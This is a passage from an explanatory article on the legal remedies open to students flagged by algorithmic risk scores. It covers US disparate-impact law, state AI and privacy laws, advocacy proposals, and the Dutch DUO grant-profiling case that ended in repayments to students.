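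Her position is much worse if the model leaves race out but flags more Black students through proxies. Her claim would then be disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more without adequate justification. Federal regulations under Title VI have long banned this. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under those regulations, so students have had to rely on federal agencies to enforce them.

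In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the ban on disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. That change did not alter the Department of Education's separate regulations for colleges. But students still depend on the Department of Education to enforce any such ban in its regulations, and under the president's order that enforcement is a low priority.

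Supporters of the change argue that disparate-impact rules push institutions to balance their numbers by race. The argument has some force, since any score will be open to some complaint of bias when groups fail at different rates. But the rules required an institution to justify a practice that caused a gap, not to eliminate every gap. To defend a proxy such as postal code, a college would have had to show why it needed it.

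### State laws and proposals for new rights

Colorado's 2024 law on AI came closest to giving the student in the example what she wants. It covered decisions with a significant effect on "education enrollment or an education opportunity", and promised people notice, reasons for an unfavorable decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal to a human. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower law from 2027, so a student there would have to check which rules apply to a given term. An adviser's email would probably not be a covered decision under either version.

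California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, also cover education, but only admission, credentials, suspension and expulsion. They don't cover flagging a student as at risk. They apply only to businesses, so public and nonprofit colleges are exempt. Virginia's privacy law lets people opt out of profiling for decisions about "education enrollment", but it exempts colleges and universities altogether.

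The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, an older law, may be more useful because it lets people sue state and local government bodies over practices that have a discriminatory effect, which federal law does not allow. A student at a public university in Illinois could probably use it against a model that relied on proxies, but she would still need figures for the whole student body to prove her case.

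In May 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on consumer scores, which companies calculate to predict people's behavior. Student risk scores fit that description. The office asked Congress to consider new protections, including rights to see and correct the data behind a score and to learn how others use the score.

Advocates were still asking for similar protections in 2026. In April, Student Defense (2026), an American legal advocacy group, published a "Student AI Bill of Rights" and called on colleges to adopt it. Students at a college that adopts it could enforce it only if it became part of the college's binding policies. EdTrust's *Higher Education Policymakers Are Focused on Preparing Students for AI* adds that students increasingly encounter AI in advising platforms before policymakers have decided who is accountable for it.

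Student Defense followed in September with a report, *Students at Stake*. Olivia Sanchez (2026), in *Student Protections Haven’t Kept Up With Higher Ed’s Adoption of AI*, summarizes the report's concerns about bias, privacy and disclosure in admissions, student services and teaching. The report considers advising and counseling especially risky because students may reveal a great deal and get wrong guidance. It collects the views of college leaders and researchers, so it is evidence of their concerns, not of how many students have been harmed. It advises colleges to ask, before buying a product, what problem it would solve and who would be accountable for it. EAB's clients could usefully have asked both questions, but the advice doesn't create any legal rights for students.

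### How Dutch students got their money back

Students in the Netherlands have won redress for unfair profiling, though the profiling was used to check their grants, not to predict their academic success. DUO, the national student finance agency, paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents, and it used a risk profile to choose whom to check for fraud. The profile gave higher scores to students who were younger, lived close to their parents or were in vocational education instead of at a university. Inspectors visited the selected students' addresses. If the inspectors concluded that a student did not live there, DUO reclaimed the extra money and usually added a fine.

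The three criteria did not include ethnic origin. But students from migrant families are more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, so the profile put them under suspicion more often. After journalists reported the pattern in June 2023, DUO stopped using the profile. An outside investigation found indirect discrimination, the European equivalent of disparate impact, and the education minister apologized in March 2024.

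In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority also concluded that the profiling was discriminatory and unlawful. That month the government announced that it would repay more than 10,000 current and former students who had lost money after such checks between 2012 and 2023. The repayments would total about €61 million, or roughly €6,000 per student. Students did not have to prove that DUO had wrongly accused them.

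In the United States, a student challenging the same profile under Title VI would have had to show that DUO chose its criteria in order to target a group, because the profile did not use origin as a criterion. In the Netherlands, students needed to show only that the criteria had an unequal effect, and DUO could not adequately justify them.

The AI Act might not have helped the Dutch students either, because it does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. DUO's staff had chosen the criteria from experience, without training a model on data. The students relied on older anti-discrimination law and on the GDPR, which apply no matter how a profile is made.

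DUO's procedures also made repayment practical. The agency had used one simple, written profile for about a decade, and Statistics Netherlands could supply figures on the migration background of the students DUO had checked. Every student who lost money had received a formal decision stating the amount, so the government knew whom to repay and how much. But when an adviser talks a flagged student out of a chemistry degree, the university issues no decision that the student could appeal, and it usually keeps no record that the score was the reason.
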